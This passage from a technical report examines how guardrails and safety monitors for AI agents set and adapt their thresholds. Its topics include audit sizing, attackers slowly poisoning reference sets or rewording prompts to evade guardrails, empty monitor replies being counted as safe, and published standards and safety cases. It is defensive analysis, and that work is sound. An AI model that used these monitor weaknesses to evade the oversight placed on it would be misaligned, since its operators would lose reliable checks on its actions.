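Counting a missing outcome as "no error" moves the threshold toward allowing more of the errors that go unreported. In the Gibbs and Candès example, every unreported false alarm raises the level by 0.005 percentage points instead of lowering it by 0.495. After 200 such outcomes, the level has doubled from 1% to 2%, and the guardrail blocks more harmless cases. If the threshold instead adapts to missed harm, unreported misses make it look too strict, and the program loosens it.

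*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that fixed thresholds exceeded their risk limit in 60% to 88% of tests under changed conditions. The adaptive rule it describes needs feedback on every answer the system gives. The rule also counts withheld answers as zero risk, so a system could meet its target by withholding more of them.

Random checks can replace most of this feedback. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) designed a rule that works without feedback on its own decisions. It sends a random share of cases to a person for labeling and uses the labels to estimate how every candidate threshold would have performed. They tested it on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 prompts reworded to evade a guardrail. The classifier gave each prompt a set of possible categories (safe, or one of 13 kinds of risk), and an error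 meant that the set omitted the correct category. The rule received labels for about 5% of prompts and needed somewhat larger sets than adaptive conformal inference, which received labels for every prompt.

The guarantee is looser than this result. The expected share of correct sets can fall below the chosen level by up to

(2√(ln M) + 1) / ∛T

where M is the number of candidate thresholds. With 32 thresholds and 8,584 prompts, that is 23 percentage points. With a million prompts it is 4.7 points, at a cost of about 10,000 labels. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of prompts doesn't depend on the guardrail's responses, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

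An operator can learn about blocked actions by having reviewers judge a random sample of them or by running some in a sandbox. A more direct method is to let a small random share of blocked actions proceed and record the results. Every harmful action in that share does real damage, so this is defensible only for actions that are easy to reverse.

### The price of audits

A random audit of unflagged cases can reveal harm that the guardrail's designers did not foresee. By the formula used earlier for rare false alarms, a 95% chance of finding at least one miss that occurs in 0.2% of these cases requires an audit of n cases, where

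n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,500

Reviewing 1,500 cases at two minutes each takes 50 hours. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the misses they see, they need to review about 1,900 cases.

In the tool-call example, the audit would need far fewer checks after the change. At least 200 of the 9,900 unflagged calls are misses, so about 150 random checks would probably find one. Before the change there were only five misses, and an equal chance of finding one would have required checking almost half of the day's unflagged calls.

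Estimating recall takes more than finding one miss. If the miss rate is 0.2%, an audit of 1,500 cases finds three misses on average, but a count of three is compatible with any rate from 0.04% to 0.58%. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% with 80% probability takes about 4,000 cases.

Operators can reduce the work of auditing by checking a larger share of the cases that score just below the threshold. If they audit 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest, each miss they find in the first group represents ten misses, and each one in the second represents 200. They should still audit the second group, because a new kind of harm may score very low. The estimate for that group will be noisy, since each miss found adds 200 to it.

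Uber also uses a language model to save labour. Pal and colleagues give a stronger model the agent's permitted functions and a recorded interaction, but not the guardrail's verdict. People then settle the cases where the two models disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the models agree, because both may miss the same attack.

### One average for many kinds of harm

A threshold can meet its overall target while results for one category get much worse. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that their rule can leave the error too high in some conditions and too low in others.

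Suppose a tenth of an assistant's harmless questions concern medicine, and a new group of customers raises the false positive rate on those questions from 1% to 8%. The average across all harmless questions rises from 1% to 1.7%, so the program raises the shared threshold until the average is 1% again. The false positive rate could then be 6.4% for medical questions and 0.4% for the rest. Medical users still face frequent refusals, and recall has fallen for fraud, violence and every other category that uses the same threshold.

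Setting a separate threshold for each category keeps a problem in one from affecting the others, but each threshold needs its own data. A category with 100 confirmed harmless cases a day would take 199 days to collect the 19,900 outcomes that guarantee an error rate within 1 percentage point of the target. False alarms also add up across categories. If a guardrail checks every message against 20 categories, each with a false positive rate of 1%, it may flag up to 20% of harmless messages.

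Recall should also be measured separately for each category, which a fixed test set makes possible. Detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80% takes 69 harmful cases per category, or about 1,400 for 20 categories. The operator should rerun the set even after changes that seem minor. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on the same tasks, varying only the numerical precision of the weights and the randomness of the output. These changes shifted the scores enough that thresholds set under one configuration were less reliable under another.

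### Reference sets that refill themselves

Some adaptive systems regularly replace their reference set with recent traffic. If the operator includes all of that traffic, missed attacks contaminate the set, and an attacker can add them slowly enough to avoid notice.

Setting the threshold from unflagged cases alone creates a different error. Their scores all lie below the current threshold, so a new threshold that flags the top 1% of them must be lower. If the scores of harmless cases don't change, the guardrail flags 2% of those cases after the second setting and 9.6% after the tenth. An operator might mistake the increase in flags for growing misuse.

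The set should therefore include flagged cases that people later found harmless, and people should check unflagged cases before adding them. Reviewing 1,000 cases at two minutes each takes about 33 hours for every reset, and the threshold lags behind the agent in the meantime. Pal and colleagues limit how many examples can come from one source so that a single user can't dominate the data. They also keep all near-copies and variants of an attack in the same dataset, either the one used to propose a change or the one used to test it.

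A program can also try to reweight old reference cases so that they resemble current traffic. Leong found that this failed without any visible error for three of four safety classifiers. The method weights each old case by an estimate of how much more common that kind of case has become, but the old and new cases differed so clearly in the classifiers' internal numbers that every old case got the same minimal weight. Compressing those numbers to 32 dimensions improved the results for changes over time, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test that fix on other kinds of change.

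### New tools and missing scores

A threshold can't adapt to actions that the guardrail never scores. If a team connects an agent to a new payment service without routing its calls through the guardrail, the alert rate may even fall as work moves to the new service. An operator can catch this by comparing the number of calls in each tool's own log with the number the guardrail scored. The operator can also require human approval for new tools until there are enough labelled cases to choose a threshold, though this delays their introduction.

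Missing scores can be mistaken for safe ones. Leong tested reasoning models as monitors with a limit on how much text they could produce. With a limit of 16 tokens (fragments of words), three of them returned no valid score in 100 attempts because they reached the limit while still reasoning. The software then treated the empty replies as a default score. An adaptive threshold would include those defaults in its calculations, so empty replies should count as guardrail failures. While the monitor is failing, the system must then either block work or let actions through unchecked.

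### Limits on loosening

All of these remedies can fail, so an operator can also limit how far the threshold may move automatically. In the earlier example with normal curves, a threshold of 2.33 gave a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. Suppose the harmless scores rise by one standard deviation while the harmful scores stay the same.

| Rule | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
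|---|---|---|---|
| Free to adapt | 3.33 | 1% | 37% |
| May not exceed 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.7% | 69% |

The limit preserves most of the recall but raises false alarms from 100 to 670 per 10,000 harmless calls. This extra work prompts someone to find out why the scores changed. Without the limit, the threshold would have adjusted to the change without anyone having to decide whether a recall of 37% is acceptable.

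One reasonable approach is to let the program tighten the guardrail on its own but require a person to approve any loosening beyond a small margin. The approver needs to see recall on the fixed test set and the latest audit results, because complaints about false alarms don't show how much harm the guardrail misses. Automatic tightening also needs a limit, because an attacker who can trigger it could stop the agent from doing useful work.

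### Three published designs

In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) describe a design that keeps a separate baseline of recent behaviour for each of an agent's goals, including the tools it uses and the order of its actions, and adjusts its alarm thresholds to past variation. It accepts a new baseline only if the agent declares a change of goal that fits its behaviour. This check is a useful safeguard against gradual drift, but because the thresholds depend on past variation, an erratic agent can deviate further before triggering an alarm.

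The test used 1,033 scenarios invented by Gemini models, which also wrote the monitoring logs and judged the results. The framework detected 99.8% of violations and stopped 58% of attempts. Its published "false positive rate" is false alarms divided by detections, whereas the usual rate divides them by harmless cases. The figures are for six components working together, so they do not show whether the adaptive thresholds helped. According to the paper, blind spots can occur where an agent relies on outside services that don't reveal their intermediate steps.

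CASEL's optional threshold rule lets an action proceed without a check only if the estimated risk is low enough, with a safety margin for limited data. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, 40,000 labelled records were enough to certify a risk limit of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 160,000 were enough for 0.009. The true risk never exceeded the limit. But the proof assumes that the records come from the same conditions as the deployment, and drift breaks that assumption.

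CASEL's results also depend on its estimates. When the simulation halved the estimated probability of error, the share of tasks with a seriously harmful action rose from 7.0% to 16.6%. Halving the estimated consequences raised it to 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a new threshold when the estimates drift, but they did not test that procedure and had not yet run their planned tests with real agents.

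Uber's guardrail is the only one of the three in production, and it adapts most cautiously. People update its written list of permitted requests, while the model that applies the list stays the same. New attacks, new features or confirmed errors can prompt an update, but the list never changes automatically. Each proposed list must pass tests on clear-cut cases, attacks and sampled live traffic. It then needs human approval, a shadow deployment and a limited rollout, and the old list stays available in case the new one does worse.

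On Uber's benchmark, one round of such changes raised detection of out-of-scope requests from 83.3% to 93.5%, with almost no change in false alarms. Pal and colleagues report that in production in 2026, the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%. These rates are encouraging for the guardrail as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of the updates, and the system has no automatic threshold.

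## Do official standards say how well a guardrail must perform?

Official standards mostly cover how companies should test and monitor AI systems. They rarely set a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate, and few treat guardrails separately from the rest of the system. An operator who needs such a limit usually has to choose and justify it.

### What the main documents require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, partly through a centre that tests advanced AI. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating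 AI Systems*, another NIST draft from 2026, offers a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is more relevant to guardrails. It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and the fourth is to validate and secure the monitors for unexpected activity.

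Other official guidance leaves guardrails out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes safeguard testing and tests of agents. It represents ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026. The White House did not disclose the framework's metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

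The EU's binding AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no figure. Providers must state the level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. European standards bodies are drafting harmonised standards to fill in such details, and a company that follows an officially adopted one can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. Many customer-service agents fall outside the high-risk category. A separate EU code of practice covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Their evaluations must be reproducible and have internal and external validity, meaning that the test supports its conclusion and that the result carries over to real conditions.

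The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a technical specification on measuring classifiers (TS 4213), a technical report on bias (TR 24027) and a standard for managing AI within an organisation (42001). MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, runs the AILuminate benchmark, which does use numerical cut-offs. Version 1.0 gives a chat system its top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its answers to hazardous prompts break the benchmark's rules, so a chatbot that refused everything would get that grade. The lower grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from two smaller models.

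| Document | What it prescribes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, benchmark draft | Process | Models and agent systems |
| NIST, TEVV-Athlon draft | Process | Whole systems |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Process | Agents and the monitors around them |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Metrics | Classifiers, including guardrails that are classifiers |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Metrics for bias | AI systems that make or support decisions |
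| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Process, and disclosure of accuracy metrics | Whole systems |
| AILuminate | A metric with numerical grades | Whole chat systems, with any guardrail included |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three NIST workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said that monitoring methods lacked trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to measure. The report also cites a finding that ISO standards and the EU's AI Act define "AI system" differently, so complying with one may not satisfy the other.

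New American guidance may be slow to arrive. In early November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that NIST's centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, the centre requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives its users (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

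### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute has published guidance specifically on safeguards against misuse, a category that includes guardrails. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions. A usage policy that forbids cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
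2. List the safeguards. Some stop harmful use of the system, some keep attackers from getting access, and some maintain the other two over time.
3. Document the evidence that they work, such as adversarial tests and results on fixed datasets, and have third parties collect or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

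This process sets no minimum level of performance. A developer can write a weak requirement in the first step and easily meet it, although outsiders who see the written justification can object.

### From testers' effort to a threshold

In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which metrics developers should use and what threshold corresponds to a given level of risk. One answer is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm.

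Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the guarded assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long each tester needs. An "uplift model" converts that time into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the probability of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant and without any assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

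The testers' results enter through p(t):

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day, and E(r) is the number of days needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. The equation means that r answers from the guarded assistant help an attacker as much as r answers from an unguarded one, but take E(r) more days to get.

Suppose ten attackers a year each work for 90 days and make one request a day when nothing stops them. A successful attack does $1 billion of damage. The probabilities in this table are invented.

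| Assistant | Requests answered in 90 days | Chance of success | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1% | $10 million | – |
| Unguarded | 90 | 1.0% | $100 million | $90 million |
| Guarded, one day of evasion per request | 45 | 0.3% | $30 million | $20 million |
| Guarded, two days of evasion per request | 30 | 0.2% | $20 million | $10 million |

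If the developer tolerates $20 million of added risk a year, evading the guardrail must take at least one day per request. The developer can then use the most permissive score threshold at which testers still need a day to evade it, since a stricter one would block more harmless requests than the risk limit requires. Recall on a fixed test set could not justify a threshold this way, because it doesn't measure how much a missed request helps an attacker.

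Testing continues after release. In the example, the developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, the risk took three months to cross the limit under their example settings. A month to respond would be too long if attackers could do the damage in a few days.

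### What the estimate assumes

The uplift model rests on six assumptions:

- Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers send a guarded assistant the same requests in the same order, only more slowly.
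- Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The safety case also assumes that the test requests represent what attackers would ask, that testers are on average more skilled than novices and have proper incentives, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. To support the assumption about testers, the example developer pays them well for successful attacks and gives them no shares in the company.

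Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. In the example above, 20 attackers instead of ten would double the added risk, and one day of evasion per request would no longer be enough. The number of attackers is an expert's guess, so the final figure is imprecise even if the testers' effort is measured carefully. A jailbreak that spreads online could also attract new attackers, contrary to the second assumption.

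The method suits harms that require many answers over weeks, but it works poorly when a single answer or tool call does the damage, as when an agent sends a refund to a thief. In such cases, an operator can directly compare the consequences of a miss with those of a false alarm.

### Tolerated error rates

Rules for monitoring after release could require operators to decide in advance how many errors they will tolerate. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) propose that organisations document these limits for false positives and false negatives and record how many occur. Organisations should also reset thresholds on a schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as model updates, then log and validate each change. Rules that suppress repeated alerts must not hide alerts about severe harm or new kinds of anomaly.

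These are researchers' proposals, and they leave the tolerated rates to each organisation. They would still make it harder to loosen a guardrail quietly, because a reviewer could compare each change with the documented limits. To count false negatives, an organisation would have to audit unflagged cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

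### Should there be common minimums?

The main argument for common minimums is that a company that sets its own limits has a reason to set them low. Buyers also can't compare guardrails whose makers use different tests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. It recommends shared benchmarks that include false positive rates on harmless prompts, with separate results for each major deployment because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several results into a judgement about which attackers a deployment can withstand.

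One objection to minimum scores is that companies would game them. Even if the rules limited both false positives and misses, a developer could train on the test cases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than they would on unseen data, and recommends keeping questions or answers private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started an evaluation programme with hidden test data, initially for models that handle images and text. Hidden data makes memorisation harder, but a company could still submit a stricter configuration than the one it sells.

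The other objection is that a single minimum can't suit every use, because a children's service and a legal research tool need different operating points. The digital rights group CDT (2024) told NIST that a model's guardrails and risk assessments may not carry over to applications other companies build on it. Minimums also become outdated, and Rao and colleagues quote a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

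Gaming is a reason to design the tests carefully, and it affects voluntary benchmarks too. The stronger objection to a general minimum is that uses vary. This matters less for a narrow and severe harm such as help with biological weapons, because different developers face similar attackers and a miss could be catastrophic in any use. For most other guardrails, a common way of reporting performance would let buyers apply their own limits.

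### A performance statement for one agent

The statement below shows what such a report could contain. The company and its figures are invented. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Agent | Answers questions from the shop's help pages and issues refunds of up to $200 |
| Policy | Version 3.2, in force since 1 August 2026 |
| Guardrail | Version 12, blocks at a score of 0.62 or more |
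| Population | Text conversations in English and Spanish, September and October 2026; no phone calls |
| Prevalence of harm | 24 of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations: 0.24% (0.16% to 0.36%) |
| False positive rate | 50 of the 9,976 harmless ones: 0.50% (0.38% to 0.66%) |
| Recall | 720 of 800 harmful test conversations: 90% (88% to 92%) |
| Lowest recall for any kind of harm | Instructions planted in emails, 160 of 200: 80% (74% to 85%) |
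| Precision | 22% to 39% across the prevalence range |
| Grounding errors | 30 of 2,000 delivered answers had an unsupported claim: 1.5% (1.1% to 2.1%); four concerned refund amounts or deadlines |
| Language gap, false positive rate | Spanish 0.90%, English 0.40%; gap of 0.5 points (0.1 to 1.0) |
| Language gap, recall | Spanish 87%, English 91%; gap of 4 points (−1 to 10) |
| Tolerated rates | False positive rate up to 1.5% in each language and recall of at least 75% for each kind of harm, judged by the worse end of the interval |
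| Retest | Every three months; after any change to the model, tools, policy or threshold; if the weekly share of blocked conversations leaves the range from 0.5% to 1.0% |

At these rates, 100,000 conversations would include about 500 that the guardrail wrongly blocked and 24 harmful ones that it missed. The recall figures come from a fixed test set, so the operator would also need to report tests by people who adapt their attacks. Spanish speakers face more wrongful blocks, and the interval for that gap excludes zero, but the recall gap could be due to chance.

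The guardrail's overall recall is 90%, but it fails its own requirement because the interval for its recall on planted instructions starts at 74%. Until it passes, the operator could have a person approve every refund that follows an incoming email. A larger test might change the result. If the guardrail caught 320 of 400 planted instructions, its recall on them would still be 80%, but the interval would start at about 76%.
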